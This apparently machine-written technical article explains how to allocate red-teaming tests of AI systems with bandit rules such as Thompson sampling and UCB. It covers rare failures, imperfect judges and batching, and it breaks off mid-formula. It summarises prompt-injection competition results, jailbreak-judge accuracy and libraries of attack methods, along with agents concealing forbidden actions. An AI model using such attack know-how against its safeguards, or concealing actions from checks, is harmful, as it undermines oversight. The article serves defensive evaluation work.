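# Bandit allocation of adversarial tests when failures are rare and evaluators make mistakes

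## Choosing tests under a budget: the bandit problem

Adversarial testing, or red-teaming, means running an AI system on inputs chosen because they might make it fail. Developers and outside evaluators do this to find harmful or broken behaviour before users do. The inputs can be requests for dangerous information, documents containing hostile instructions, or ordinary customer-service tasks where a mistake costs money. Each run uses some of the testing budget, so the tester has to decide which inputs to run and how many times to run each one. A tester who uses earlier results to decide faces a version of the multi-armed bandit problem, which statisticians, economists and computer scientists have studied for decades.

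The bandit problem takes its name from gambling. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) describes a gambler at a slot machine with several levers, or arms. Each arm pays out at its own rate, which the gambler can learn only by pulling it. Pulling the arm that has paid best so far earns money now, while pulling another might reveal a better one. In adversarial testing the payout is a failure of the system, so what the bandit literature calls a success is here an output in which the system did something wrong.

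### Why testers cannot run everything

Cost is the most obvious obstacle. *EarlyEval* (2026) reports the cost of testing agents, which are language models that work through a task in many steps using tools. Running one agent once through SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks, costs several hundred dollars with a frontier model. On SWE-bench Multimodal, where tasks run longer, a pass with the most expensive of three models cost more than $2,200. A development cycle can include dozens of such passes.

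A tester can reduce the cost of evaluation by choosing a subset of tasks in advance. In *Evaluating More with Less*, Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues (2026) cut the cost of a pass with the model GPT 5.2 Codex from $225 to $47 by running 100 of the 500 tasks. When they ran tasks that a language model guessed were hard, 53.0% exposed a failure, compared with 27.4% of tasks picked at random. But they select all the tasks before running the agent, so earlier results can't affect which tasks are run later. Bandit methods use the results so far to choose the next task.

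Feedback matters more when failures are rare, as they often are in safety testing. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out that evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models handle billions a day. They also found that many queries produce the unwanted behaviour with a probability above zero but under 1%, so one run without a failure is weak evidence that a query is safe. A query with a 1% chance of failing on each run will get through 100 runs without a failure about 37% of the time.

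In a public competition that Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, 464 people made 271,588 attempts to subvert AI agents through the material those agents read. Of these, 8,648 succeeded, or about 3%. Against the most robust model, Claude Opus 4.5, 0.5% of some 12,000 attempts succeeded, in only 13 of 37 scenarios. These are not failure rates for a fixed set of inputs, because participants chose their own targets and an attempt could count as a success only if its author submitted it for judging. Still, a tester should expect a similar pattern in a well-defended system, where most options produce no failures and a few produce them occasionally.

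The obvious default is to give every option the same number of runs. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury (2026), in *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation*, measured how many trials this wastes, using 70 airline customer-service scenarios with 824 recorded trials. The agent never failed in 24 of the scenarios. With a budget of 50 trials, equal shares put 34.2% of the trials into those 24, while a bandit rule that also took account of what each scenario involved put in 2.8%. Failures were common in this set (roughly four trials in ten under equal shares, going by the paper's cost figures), so the rule got useful feedback almost at once, which a tester looking for rare failures can't count on.

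Equal shares are still useful because a random sample of tasks gives an unbiased estimate of the system's overall success rate, as Asgari and colleagues note. A tester who concentrates on failures loses that estimate. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury also warn that a scenario with few trials is unexamined and can't be presumed safe.

### What can serve as an arm

An *arm* is one of the options the tester can choose to test. A *test* is one run of the system on an input from that arm, followed by a verdict on the output. An arm's *failure rate*, θ, is the probability that the system truly fails on a test of that arm. The *budget* is the total number of tests. A *batch* is the set of tests the tester picks in one round, before seeing any of their results, as is normal when many tests run in parallel.

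The smallest possible arm is a single prompt. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Kher, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats each prompt in a fixed benchmark as an arm, and a test is one generated output plus a yes-or-no label. Repeating a prompt makes sense only because the system's output varies from run to run. As a practical starting point, the paper also assumes that prompts are independent, so testers can't use a failure on one prompt to predict failures on a near-identical one. Every rewording of the same request therefore needs its own tests.

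For adaptive choice to help, the arms must also differ. Kher and colleagues tried to count how many of 100 harmful prompts a model refuses more than 95% of the time. The model refused nearly all of them, and adaptive choice did little better than cycling through the prompts in order. When the threshold was 80% or lower, adaptive choice again reduced the number of tests needed, because the tester could settle the easy prompts quickly and spend the rest of the budget on the doubtful ones.

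A scenario is a larger unit, which in the airline tests fixed a customer's goal, the state of the bookings and the rules the agent had to follow. A second language model played the customer, so the failure rate averages over the variation in both models. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury list the assumption of independence as a limitation here too, since scenarios that involve the same operation probably fail in the same ways.

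The arm can also be a whole family of inputs. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) uses a fixed library of 30 attack methods as its arms, and *Red-Bandit* (2025) uses styles of attack. Grouping inputs into families leaves fewer arms with more tests on each, and lets a result on one input inform the choice of the next. But the failure rate becomes an average over whichever inputs the family supplies. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* stresses that an attack's success depends on the request, the model and the defence around it, and its online rules start learning afresh for each pairing of model and defence. A family with a failure rate of 1% might contain 100 inputs that each fail once in 100 runs, or one input that always fails and 99 that never do. Counts kept per family cannot distinguish these cases, and the difference matters to anyone trying to fix the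 system.

The basic bandit model assumes that each arm has an unknown but fixed failure rate. If a developer patches the system between rounds, or the program that writes the attacks improves, old results no longer predict new ones.

### Evaluators and their mistakes

The *evaluator* is the program, classifier, language model or person that decides whether an output is a failure. In most scenarios, Dziemian and colleagues used a program to check whether the agent had taken the forbidden action and a language model to check whether the agent's reply concealed it. A *flag* is a verdict of failure, whether or not it is correct.

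Three numbers describe how far to trust an evaluator's flags. The *false-positive rate*, f, is the share of harmless outputs that the evaluator flags. *Sensitivity*, s, is the share of true failures that it flags. *Precision* is the share of flags that are true failures, and it depends on both the evaluator and how common failures are.

An arm with failure rate θ therefore draws flags at the rate

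f + (s − f)θ.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) and *Noisy but Valid* (2026) both rely on the same relation, in different notation. The flag rate equals the true failure rate at every possible value only if the evaluator is perfect. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows that an imperfect evaluator's errors push the measured rate up when the true rate is low and down when it is high. For an evaluator with a 1% false-positive rate and 90% sensitivity, the two effects cancel at a true rate of about 9%. Rare failures occur at rates far below that, so the flag rate overstates them.

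*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared four automated judges with the majority vote of three people on 596 outputs. A classifier trained for the job had a sensitivity of 97.4% and a precision of 83.5%. Three general language models had precision between 81% and 94%, but their sensitivity ranged from 6% to 65%. The reported figures imply that about 270 of the outputs were harmful, which puts the classifier's false-positive rate near 16%. Two of the language models had false-positive rates near 1%, but they caught only 17% and 6% of the harmful outputs. All three language models were small and open, with untuned instructions, so better judges may well exist. Still, an evaluator with a 1% false-positive rate and 90% sensitivity would be much better than any of these four.

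### Keeping count with the Beta distribution

The tester needs some way to record what the results so far imply about each arm. The standard tool is the Beta distribution, a probability distribution over numbers between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. Its density at θ is proportional to

θ^(α−1) × (1−θ)^(β−1).

The usual prior is the flat Beta(1, 1), under which every failure rate from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. *Further Optimal Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling* (2012) uses this prior for every arm.

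After each test, Bayes' rule multiplies the density by the probability of the observed result, which is θ for a failure and 1−θ for a non-failure. This raises one exponent by 1, so the distribution is still a Beta. A failure adds 1 to α and a non-failure adds 1 to β, so after n tests with r failures the arm's distribution is Beta(1 + r, 1 + n − r). This updated distribution is the arm's *posterior*. Its parameters count the failures and non-failures, starting from one imaginary result of each kind. The posterior has mean α/(α + β) and narrows as the counts grow. If the arms are independent, the tester needs to update only the arm just tested, as *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) explains.

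An untested arm has a mean of one half. After 100 tests without a failure, its distribution is Beta(1, 101), with a mean just under 1%. If one of the 100 tests had failed, it would be Beta(2, 100), with a mean just under 2%. This small difference comes entirely from a single result. Thompson sampling, a widely used allocation rule, draws one plausible failure rate per arm from these distributions and tests the arm with the highest draw.

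The update treats each verdict as correct, so if the tester enters flags as failures, the posterior settles on the arm's flag rate rather than its failure rate. Kher and colleagues make the related point that when a judge's verdicts vary at random, the estimated rate describes the whole evaluation pipeline rather than the system alone.

### A running example

Suppose a tester has 100 arms. Ninety never fail, nine fail on average once in 1,000 tests, and one fails on average once in 100. The tester doesn't know which is which. The budget covers 10,000 tests, run in 50 rounds of 200, and the evaluator has the 1% false-positive rate and 90% sensitivity used above. Splitting the tests equally gives each arm 100. The table shows the expected results. Its last row is for a tester who knew the best arm from the start.

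| Arms tested | Failure rate | Tests | True failures | True failures flagged | False flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 that never fail | 0 | 9,000 | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| 9 that rarely fail | 0.001 | 900 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 9 |
| 1 best arm | 0.01 | 100 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| **All, equal shares** | | **10,000** | **1.9** | **1.7** | **100** |
| **Best arm only** | 0.01 | **10,000** | **100** | **90** | **99** |

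Splitting the budget equally among the arms finds about 1.9 true failures on average, with a 15% chance of finding none. It also produces about 100 false flags, so precision is 1.7%, and a person checking flags by hand would read about 60 for each real failure. Putting every test on the best arm raises precision to 48% with almost the same number of false flags. The same evaluator would have scored about 99% on the 596 outputs in Gao's comparison, where nearly half were harmful.

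This shortfall is called *regret*, the expected number of true failures lost by not always testing the arm that fails most often. Each test of an arm with failure rate θ adds θ* − θ to regret, where θ* is the best arm's rate. Under equal shares, the 9,000 tests on arms that never fail add 0.01 each, or 90 in total, and the 900 tests on the rarely failing arms add 0.009 each, or 8.1. Regret is therefore 98.1 out of a possible 100. It includes true failures whether or not the evaluator caught them. It does not measure whether 100 failures from one arm are what the tester wants, which depends on the goal.

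The comparison is with a tester who knows the failure rates but not how each run will turn out. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury use a stricter benchmark, an oracle that picks the worst failures from the recorded trials after the fact. With 50 trials and failures weighted by their consequences, splitting the trials equally achieved 25% of the oracle's total, while their bandit rule achieved 86%.

To do anything similar in the running example, a bandit rule must first find the good arm in time. If the opening round gives each arm two tests, the chance of seeing even one true failure is under 4%. *Red-Bandit* did better than a rival attack method only when the query budget allowed enough exploration, and 50 rounds may not be enough here. The rule must also avoid being misled by false flags, and the same opening round produces two of them on average. Even after 100 tests per arm, when the best arm averages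 1.9 flags, about 24 of the 90 harmless arms will have two or more by chance.

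## Thompson sampling, one test at a time

William Thompson proposed this rule in 1933 for clinical trials that compare two treatments. Russo and colleagues recount that researchers largely ignored it for decades, although several reinvented it independently. The first strong guarantees date from 2011 and 2012, and a new one appeared in July 2026. For most of what follows, we assume the evaluator is always right, so every flag is a true failure.

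### Three arms and their draws

Suppose a tester has run arm A 100 times and seen one failure, arm B 100 times without a failure, and arm C only 10 times, also without a failure. With a flat prior, the posteriors are Beta(2, 100), Beta(1, 101) and Beta(1, 11). Thompson sampling chooses every test in the same way:

1. Draw one number at random from each arm's posterior.
2. Test the arm with the highest draw.
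3. Update that arm's posterior with the result, and start again with fresh draws.

Say the draws are 0.013 for A, 0.004 for B and 0.061 for C. The tester runs C. If the system doesn't fail, C's posterior becomes Beta(1, 12) and the other two don't change. The next draws might be 0.024, 0.009 and 0.017, in which case the tester runs A. If the system fails this time, A's posterior becomes Beta(3, 100).

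Each draw is a plausible failure rate, and Russo and colleagues warn against confusing it with a plausible test result. A rule that simulated one test result per arm would get zero for all three arms about nine times in ten here, leaving no basis for choosing among them.

Drawing in this way gives each arm a chance of selection equal to the posterior probability that it is the best arm. The tester doesn't know the three true failure rates, but given the results so far, the posterior describes how probable each combination of rates is. The three draws come from that same distribution. So the probability that C has the highest draw must equal the probability that C has the highest true rate. As a formula, with p for an arm's posterior density and F for the posterior probability that an arm's rate lies below x, it is

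P(C is best) = ∫ p_C(x) F_A(x) F_B(x) dx.

For these counts, the integral gives 79% for C, 16% for A and 5% for B. The tester never has to compute it, because taking the highest draw selects each option with these same probabilities.

C gets most of the choices even though only A has ever failed, because ten tests are weak evidence. Under C's posterior, there is still an even chance that its failure rate is above 6%. If 40 more tests of C found no failure, and A and B were not tested again, C's share of the next choices would fall to 39% and A's would be 47%. All these percentages depend on the flat prior. A tester who began by assuming that failures are rare would draw lower numbers for C.

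### Other rules on the same counts

A greedy rule tests whichever arm has the highest observed share of failures. That is A, at 1%, against zero for B and C. A's share can shrink but never return to zero, and B and C can't improve without tests, so the greedy rule runs A for the rest of the budget. When failures are rare, this means that the first arm to fail gets everything. (A greedy rule based on posterior means would start with C, whose mean is 8.3%, because the flat prior is itself optimistic about arms with few tests.)

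The problem also arises when failures are common. Russo and colleagues simulated three arms with rates of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, running each rule 10,000 times with 1,000 tests per run. The greedy rule, which here used posterior means, sometimes settled permanently on one of the lower-rate arms. By the last test, Thompson sampling chose the best arm in the vast majority of runs.

The usual patch is ε-greedy, which follows the greedy choice with probability 1 − ε and otherwise picks an arm at random. With ε = 0.1, A gets 93.3% of the next choices and B and C get 3.3% each, even though the tester knows far less about C than about B. Russo and colleagues give a starker case. Two arms have had 1,000 tests each, with 600 and 400 successes, and a third has had five tests with two. Thompson sampling chooses these arms with probabilities of about 0.82, 0 and 0.18, while the random choices in ε-greedy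 go to the second arm as often as to the third. (The tutorial also labels the third posterior Beta(4, 6), which would give about 0.10. The 0.18 fits the counts.)

With ε fixed, the random tests never stop, so regret grows in proportion to the number of tests. *Algorithms for multi-armed bandit problems* (2014) notes that no better bound is possible. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012) describes a version in which ε shrinks as K/(d²t), where K is the number of arms, t is the number of tests so far and d is a number below the smallest gap between the best arm and any other. Regret then grows only logarithmically, but performance drops quickly if d is not close to that gap, which the tester doesn't know. Even knowing the gap might not help, since in the running example it is 0.009, and under the formula the first 1.2 million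 tests would all be random.

Upper-confidence-bound rules, or UCB rules, replace randomness with optimism. For each arm the tester computes the highest failure rate that the results can reasonably support, then tests the arm for which this number is highest. In the version that Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi analyse, an arm with n tests gets the index

observed share of failures + √(α ln t / 2n),

where α sets how cautious the rule is. With α = 2, the indices are 0.24 for A, 0.23 for B and 0.73 for C, so the tester runs C. The choice involves no chance, and if C kept producing nothing, the tester would run it about 80 more times in a row before going back to A.

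An upper limit of 0.24 is far too generous for an arm that has failed once in 100 tests. The square-root term comes from an inequality that holds for any results between 0 and 1, so it has to allow for the most variable case, a failure rate of one half. A tighter rule called KL-UCB uses the KL divergence between two yes-or-no results with probabilities p and q:

kl(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

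kl(p, q) measures how much one test helps, on average, to tell an arm with rate p from an arm with rate q. It is zero when p = q and grows as they move apart. The version of the KL-UCB index in *Thompson Sampling* (Kaufmann, Korda and Munos, 2012) is the largest q for which n × kl(observed share, q) stays below ln t + ln ln T, where T is the total budget. With the running example's T = 10,000, the indices drop to 0.10, 0.07 and 0.53.

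| Arm | Tests | Failures | Thompson sampling, chance of next test | ε-greedy (ε = 0.1), chance of next test | UCB index | KL-UCB index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 1 | 16% | 93.3% | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| B | 100 | 0 | 5% | 3.3% | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| C | 10 | 0 | 79% | 3.3% | 0.73 | 0.53 |

Both UCB rules would test C next.

### The regret that no rule can avoid

Any rule that has to discover the best arm must spend some tests on weaker ones. In 1985 Lai and Robbins worked out how many. Write θᵢ for the failure rate of weaker arm i, θ* for the best rate and Δᵢ = θ* − θᵢ for the gap. In the long run, a good rule must test arm i at least

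ln T / kl(θᵢ, θ*)

times on average. Each of these tests costs Δᵢ in expected failures, so arm i contributes at least Δᵢ ln T / kl(θᵢ, θ*) to regret.

A rule is "good" here if, whatever the failure rates, the number of tests it runs on each weaker arm grows more slowly than any power of T, even T^0.01. Without this condition the result would be false, because a rule that always tests the first arm has no regret when that arm is best.

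The proof, which Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi set out for two arms, compares the real problem with an altered one in which the weaker arm has a rate just above θ*. A tester can only tell the two problems apart by testing that arm. Each test of it makes the altered problem less probable relative to the real one, on average by a factor of e^(−kl). If the rule tests the arm noticeably fewer than ln T / kl times, a record typical of the real problem still has a probability of more than about 1/T in the altered one. But in the altered problem that arm is the best, so neglecting it wastes almost all T tests. Because this happens with a probability somewhat above 1/T, the expected loss grows as a power of T, which means the rule wasn't good.

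A test case from Kaufmann and colleagues shows the size of the bound. It has 20,000 tests and ten arms, one with a rate of 0.1 and three each with rates of 0.05, 0.02 and 0.01. Always running the best arm would produce 2,000 failures on average. The formula requires about 590 tests of each arm with rate 0.05 but only about 140 of each arm with rate 0.01, because a bigger difference from the best arm takes fewer tests to detect. The unavoidable regret across the nine weaker arms is about 173 failures, and each doubling of the budget adds about 12. Dividing the tests equally among all ten arms would give an expected regret of 1,320 failures.

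Using the KL divergence makes a large difference here. *Further Optimal Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling* quotes the standard guarantee for UCB1, a common UCB rule. That guarantee has the gap squared in place of the KL divergence and a larger constant in front. For the same ten arms, it allows a regret of more than 10,000, five times the number of failures there are to find.

### What the proofs establish for Thompson sampling

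*Analysis of Thompson Sampling for the multi-armed bandit problem* (2011) was the first to show that the regret of Thompson sampling grows only with ln T. Its bound was still looser than the Lai–Robbins limit. A year later Kaufmann and colleagues closed the difference for yes-or-no results. For any small number η, they showed, regret is at most

(1 + η) × Σ Δᵢ (ln T + ln ln T) / kl(θᵢ, θ*) + C,

where C depends on η and on the failure rates but not on T. As T grows, the first term dominates and η can be as small as one likes, so in the long run no good rule does better. The catch is C, which can be large, and a tester with a fixed budget may never reach the stage where it stops mattering.

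The hard part of the proof is handling bad luck on the best arm. Suppose the best arm has a true failure rate of 1% but has gone 100 tests without a failure. A greedy rule may never return to it. Under Thompson sampling, its posterior is Beta(1, 101), and a draw exceeds 1% with probability 0.36. This posterior doesn't change while the tester runs other arms, so the probability stays at 0.36 every round. The extra tests on the weaker arms bring their draws down towards their true rates, which are lower, so the best arm eventually has the highest draw and is tested again. Kaufmann and colleagues use this argument to bound how often the best arm can remain short of tests.

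*Further Optimal Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling*, by Agrawal and Goyal, uses a simpler form of the same idea. The analysis uses a threshold between the weaker arm's rate and the best arm's rate, where p is the probability that the best arm's draw exceeds the threshold. As long as the weaker arm's results and draw are near its true rate, that arm is at most (1 − p)/p times as likely to be selected as the best arm. This ratio shrinks quickly as the best arm is tested more.

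In the experiments of Kaufmann and colleagues, Thompson sampling had the lowest mean regret of the rules they compared on the ten arms, over 50,000 repetitions. Some rules had lower mean regret than the Lai–Robbins formula gives, which is possible because the formula applies only as the number of rounds goes to infinity. Thompson sampling also needed the least computation of the rules known to match the formula in that limit, since it makes one random draw per arm where KL-UCB solves a small optimisation problem.

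The logarithmic bound becomes useless when two arms are nearly equal. As the gap Δ shrinks, kl shrinks roughly with its square, so Δ/kl grows without limit. Yet testing the wrong arm throughout can't cost more than ΔT, which goes to zero. The worst case lies in between, where the gap is just too small to detect within the budget. Agrawal and Goyal therefore also proved a gap-free bound for Thompson sampling, of order

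√(KT ln T),

with a constant that doesn't depend on the failure rates. No rule can guarantee better than order √(KT), so the room for improvement is a logarithmic factor. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) still gives this bound for Thompson sampling with Beta priors. If the failure rates really do come from the prior and one averages over it, even the logarithm disappears, and *Prior-free and prior-dependent regret bounds for Thompson Sampling* puts the regret at no more than 14√(KT). For the running example √(KT) is 1,000, ten times the number of failures available, so neither bound rules anything out there.

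These results assume that each arm has a fixed failure rate, that its results are independent of one another, and that the tester sees each result before choosing the next test. They also assume that the verdicts are correct. If the tester enters flags as failures, the bounds apply to missed flags rather than missed failures. The flat prior only sets the starting counts. It doesn't have to be true for the logarithmic and gap-free bounds, which hold for any fixed set of failure rates.

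Thompson sampling can also use graded results. If an evaluator scores severity between 0 and 1, the tester can flip a coin that lands heads with probability equal to the score and record heads as a failure. However, all the bounds concern averages over many repetitions, and a single testing campaign may do much worse. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi note that UCB rules have a small chance of losing a fixed fraction of everything available, and that this chance shrinks only as a power of the budget.

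### At most twice the mistakes of any other rule

Regret measures how much worse a tester does than someone who already knows the best arm. No real tester could match that standard, so a large regret may only mean that the problem is hard. *Thompson Sampling Is 2-Competitive for Mistakes* (Sellke and Valiant, 2026) instead compares Thompson sampling with the best rule that starts from the same prior and must learn from its own tests.

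They count *mistakes*, meaning tests of any arm other than the best one. They prove that for every budget T, the expected number of mistakes under Thompson sampling is at most twice that of any other rule. The bound has no unknown constants and doesn't require T to be large. Guha and Munagala (2014), in *Stochastic Regret Minimization via Thompson Sampling*, had conjectured this, proved it for two arms and for a case where a single test reveals everything about an arm, and shown that no factor smaller than two would do.

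The factor is easiest to see when only one test remains. Let qᵢ be the posterior probability that arm i is best. Picking the arm with the highest probability, q_max, minimizes the chance of a mistake, which is then 1 − q_max. Thompson sampling picks arm i with probability qᵢ, and that pick is right with probability qᵢ, so its chance of a mistake is 1 − Σqᵢ². For the three arms above, the minimum is 21% and Thompson sampling's chance is 35%. Thompson sampling's chance of a mistake is never more than twice the minimum, and with two arms it comes close to twice when the tester is nearly sure which arm is best.

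With more tests to come, a choice also affects what the tester learns. A clever rule might accept a mistake now for the sake of information that prevents many later, and the proof has to show that Thompson sampling doesn't fall too far behind in this respect. The key is an inequality for a single step. With n + 1 tests left, the best rule's expected mistakes are at least the sum of two quantities:

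- half the probability that Thompson sampling makes a mistake on the next test;
- the mistakes the best rule would expect over the remaining n tests if Thompson sampling had chosen the first one.

Applying this inequality repeatedly, from the last test back to the first, gives the factor of two for the whole budget.

To prove the inequality, Sellke and Valiant work out how much is lost by testing the wrong arm first. Suppose the best rule would test arm a first and then follow some plan, but Thompson sampling has drawn arm i. A tester who has the result from i can imitate the plan. She saves that result, tests a, and then follows the plan. When the plan first calls for i, she uses the saved result instead of running a test. Her tests are the same as the plan's, except for one extra test of a and one omitted test. The omitted test is of i if the plan ever uses i, and otherwise it is the plan's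 last test.

The imitation loses little if the omitted test would often have been a mistake anyway. It must be a mistake at least half as often as two independent draws from the posterior have different best arms. To show this, the proof compares the true arms with an imaginary set drawn from the same posterior, whose best arm is i. When the two sets have different best arms, the imaginary set's best arm is better than the true set's half the time, by symmetry. In most of these cases the omitted test is a mistake. The exceptions are cases where the omitted test is of the true best arm, and these arise only if the plan never tests i.

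We now swap the true and imaginary versions of every arm that the plan never tests. The tester has seen nothing from those arms while following the plan, so the swapped situation is exactly as probable as the original, and the plan runs as before. But the imaginary winner is now the best true arm. The omitted test is always of an arm that the plan does use, so that test is now a mistake. The swap therefore pairs every awkward case with a different, equally probable case in which the omitted test is a mistake. Sellke and Valiant credit this proof to an early version of GPT-5.6, a language model.

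The theorem covers more than yes-or-no failures. Each arm has a fixed score and a stream of observations, and the observations may depend on the score in any way at all, provided the prior describes how. An arm could be a family of inputs that each either always or never break the system, with every test revealing one more of them. The score can also be the true failure rate while the stream consists of verdicts from an unreliable evaluator. Thompson sampling then has to draw from the posterior for the true rate given the flags, which is different from entering flags as failures in a Beta distribution. (The Lai–Robbins limit has a similar extension. Gajane, Urvoy and Kaufmann (2017), in *Corrupt Bandits for Preserving Local Privacy*, derive one in which the KL divergence compares rates of observed feedback.)

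However, the number of mistakes doesn't determine how many failures a rule misses. Suppose three arms fail at rates of 1%, 0.9% and 0. A rule that makes 1,000 mistakes, all on the second arm, misses one failure on average, while a rule that makes 500, all on the third, misses five. So a rule that makes at most twice as many mistakes as the best possible rule can still have more than twice its regret, unless all the weaker arms are about equally bad. The guarantee is also trivial when the best possible rule would spend more than half the budget on the wrong arms, which could easily happen when failures are rare, because twice that amount exceeds the whole budget.

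The prior must also be right, because the theorem's guarantee holds only on average over it. With a flat prior on each of 100 arms' failure rates, the tester would expect the best arm to fail about 99% of the time. The running example, where the best arm fails 1% of the time, is so improbable under that prior that the guarantee has almost no bearing on it.

The arms must also be independent. Near-identical prompts violate this, and so does knowing that exactly one arm in 100 is the best, because evidence against one arm then counts in favour of the rest. An arm may change only when someone tests it, so the theorem doesn't apply if a developer patches the system midway. The budget can be uncertain as long as it doesn't depend on the arms, so the theorem covers a tester who might lose access at any moment but not one who stops at the first failure. The tester must also update the posterior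 after every test, but in the running example 200 tests are already under way before any verdict arrives.

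## Choosing a whole batch from one posterior

When 200 tests have to start together, the simplest approach is to repeat the Thompson sampling step 200 times without updating the posteriors. Each repetition uses fresh draws and adds one arm to a list. The tests then run in parallel, and the tester updates the counts when all the verdicts are in. As before, we assume that the evaluator is always right.

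The probability that each entry in the batch names a given arm equals the posterior probability that the arm is the best. An arm with a 60% chance of being best gets 120 of the 200 tests on average, and between about 106 and 134 in 95% of batches. It gets just as many if the 60% is the result of false flags. The repeats are intended, since a batch can't concentrate on a promising arm without them.

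### From an even spread to a concentrated one

In round one of the running example, all 100 arms have the same flat posterior, so each arm has a 1% chance of being picked at every draw. Arms get two tests on average, but about 13 get none and about five get five or more. The best arm gets no tests 13% of the time.

If the first batch contains no true failure, as is likely, an arm with two tests has a posterior mean of one quarter, while an untested arm still has a mean of one half. The 13 or so untested arms then win about 82% of the draws for round two, which gives them about 12 tests each. A tester who saw every result would have moved on after the first few, but a tester working in batches orders all twelve before seeing any of their results. At this early stage, this doesn't reduce the expected number of failures, because the arms that the first batch missed are no worse than the others.

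The delay does more harm when the arms already have different records. In the previous section's example, A had one failure in 100 tests, B had none in 100 and C had none in 10. A batch of 200 tests would send about 158 to C, 33 to A and 9 to B. If tests were chosen one at a time, C's share would fall to about 39% after 40 more tests of C without a failure, but in the batch it stays at 79% throughout. If none of the 200 tests finds a failure, C's share drops to 13%, but only in the next batch.

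The delay matters less later in a campaign. An arm with 20 failures in 2,000 tests has a posterior mean of about 1%, and another 120 tests will hardly change it. The last draw in the batch therefore uses almost the same posterior as a sequential draw would.

### Other ways to fill a batch

Karpov and Zhang (2021), in *Batched Thompson Sampling for Multi-Armed Bandits*, compute each arm's probability of being best once, at the start of the batch, and give the arm that share of the tests. This is the number of tests the arm would get on average from random draws. An arm with a 60% probability gets exactly 120 tests in a batch of 200, and every arm gets exactly two in round one of the running example. They note that this performs much like drawing at random when batches are large.

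Rounding can leave an arm untested, though. In a batch of 200, an arm with a 0.1% chance of being best has a proportional share of 0.2 tests. If the tester rounds down, the arm gets no tests until results from other arms raise its chance. Random draws would still pick it in about one batch out of five. With 100 arms and few failures, the best arm could easily have a chance this low for some time.

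UCB rules have a bigger problem with batches. A UCB rule picks the arm with the highest index, and the indices don't change until results arrive, so a tester who applied it 200 times to A, B and C would put all 200 tests on C. Menet, Terzić and colleagues (2025), in *Thompson Sampling via Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, make the same point about deterministic rules in general. These rules need an added mechanism to vary the batch, whereas independent posterior draws vary without one.

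One such mechanism forbids repeats within a batch. The tester draws once for each arm and tests the k arms with the highest draws, so each arm enters the batch with the posterior probability that it is among the k best. This makes sense if a second test of the same arm would add nothing, as with a single prompt to a system whose output never varies. Otherwise it limits how often the tester can use the best arm. With batches of 20 in the running example, the best arm gets at most 500 tests, one in each batch. Even if every batch included all ten arms that ever fail, the tester would find only 9.5 true failures on average, out of a possible 100. Batches of 200 are even worse, because the tester would have to run each of the 100 arms twice in every batch, which is the same as equal shares.

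*The Impact of Batch Learning in Stochastic Bandits* (Provodin, Gajane and colleagues, 2021) mentions two earlier studies of this kind of restriction. Anantharam and colleagues (1987) allowed each arm at most once per batch, and Jun and colleagues (2016) allowed a limited number of repeats. The 2016 study aimed to identify the k best arms rather than to collect as many failures as possible.

Another option is to fill the batch one test at a time and imagine a result for each pending test. The effect depends heavily on what the tester imagines. Suppose C has 40 tests pending. If the tester enters the expected result for each, one-twelfth of a failure, C's mean stays at 8.3% while its posterior narrows around that value. C's share rises from 79% to about 96%, although C has never failed. If the tester draws the results at random from the posterior, C's share stays at 79% on average. If the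 tester imagines 40 non-failures, C's share falls to 39%, as it would after 40 real ones.

When failures are rare, imagining non-failures is usually close to the truth. In the first round of the running example, it would be exactly right 96% of the time, and in those cases the tester would choose the same tests as in the sequential case. In later rounds, an arm that should get 120 tests gets somewhat fewer, because each imagined non-failure makes it look slightly worse. The tester replaces the imagined results with the real ones after each batch, so the error doesn't build up.

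A diversity term lowers an arm's score when the batch already contains similar arms. The tester has to decide how to measure similarity and how much weight to give it, since the basic bandit model doesn't determine either. The term does address a real problem, because near-duplicate arms can take up much of a batch. If 50 of the 100 arms are rewordings of the same request and the priors are independent and flat, half of round one's tests go to those 50. If the prior treated them as exactly alike, they would count as one arm and get about four tests in total.

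Kandasamy, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2017), in *Asynchronous Parallel Bayesian Optimisation via Thompson Sampling*, argue that Thompson sampling doesn't need diversity terms because its randomness already spreads the batch. Adding a diversity scheme from the literature gave about the same or slightly worse results on many of their problems. But their posterior was a Gaussian process, a model in which similar inputs tend to have similar scores, so it would already account for rewordings of the same test. Their result may not hold for a tester who treats every arm as independent.

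### How few batches are enough

A tester who runs all T tests in one batch can't use any result to choose another test. Splitting them into T batches of one test each gives the sequential case. Theorists have shown that a tester needs surprisingly few batches to come close to sequential regret.

In the simplest case, with two arms and two batches, the tester splits the first batch of t tests equally between the arms. If one arm is much worse than the other, the tester wastes half of those tests, a loss of order t. If the arms differ by only about 1/√t, the tester can't reliably tell them apart after the first batch and may put the whole second batch on the wrong one, a loss of about T/√t, where T is the total number of tests. The two losses balance when t is about T^(2/3), or roughly 460 tests out of 10,000.

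With more batches, the tester can start with a smaller batch and increase the size as evidence accumulates. *Batched bandit problems* (2015) shows that about log₂ ln T batches are enough for T tests on two arms to match the best regret bound that doesn't depend on the gap between the arms, which is of order √T. For 10,000 tests, that is about three batches.

Gao, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem*, extended this to K arms. Their rule gives all remaining arms equal shares within a batch and then drops those that have clearly fallen behind. With B batches its regret is at most

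K T^(1/B) / Δ_min,

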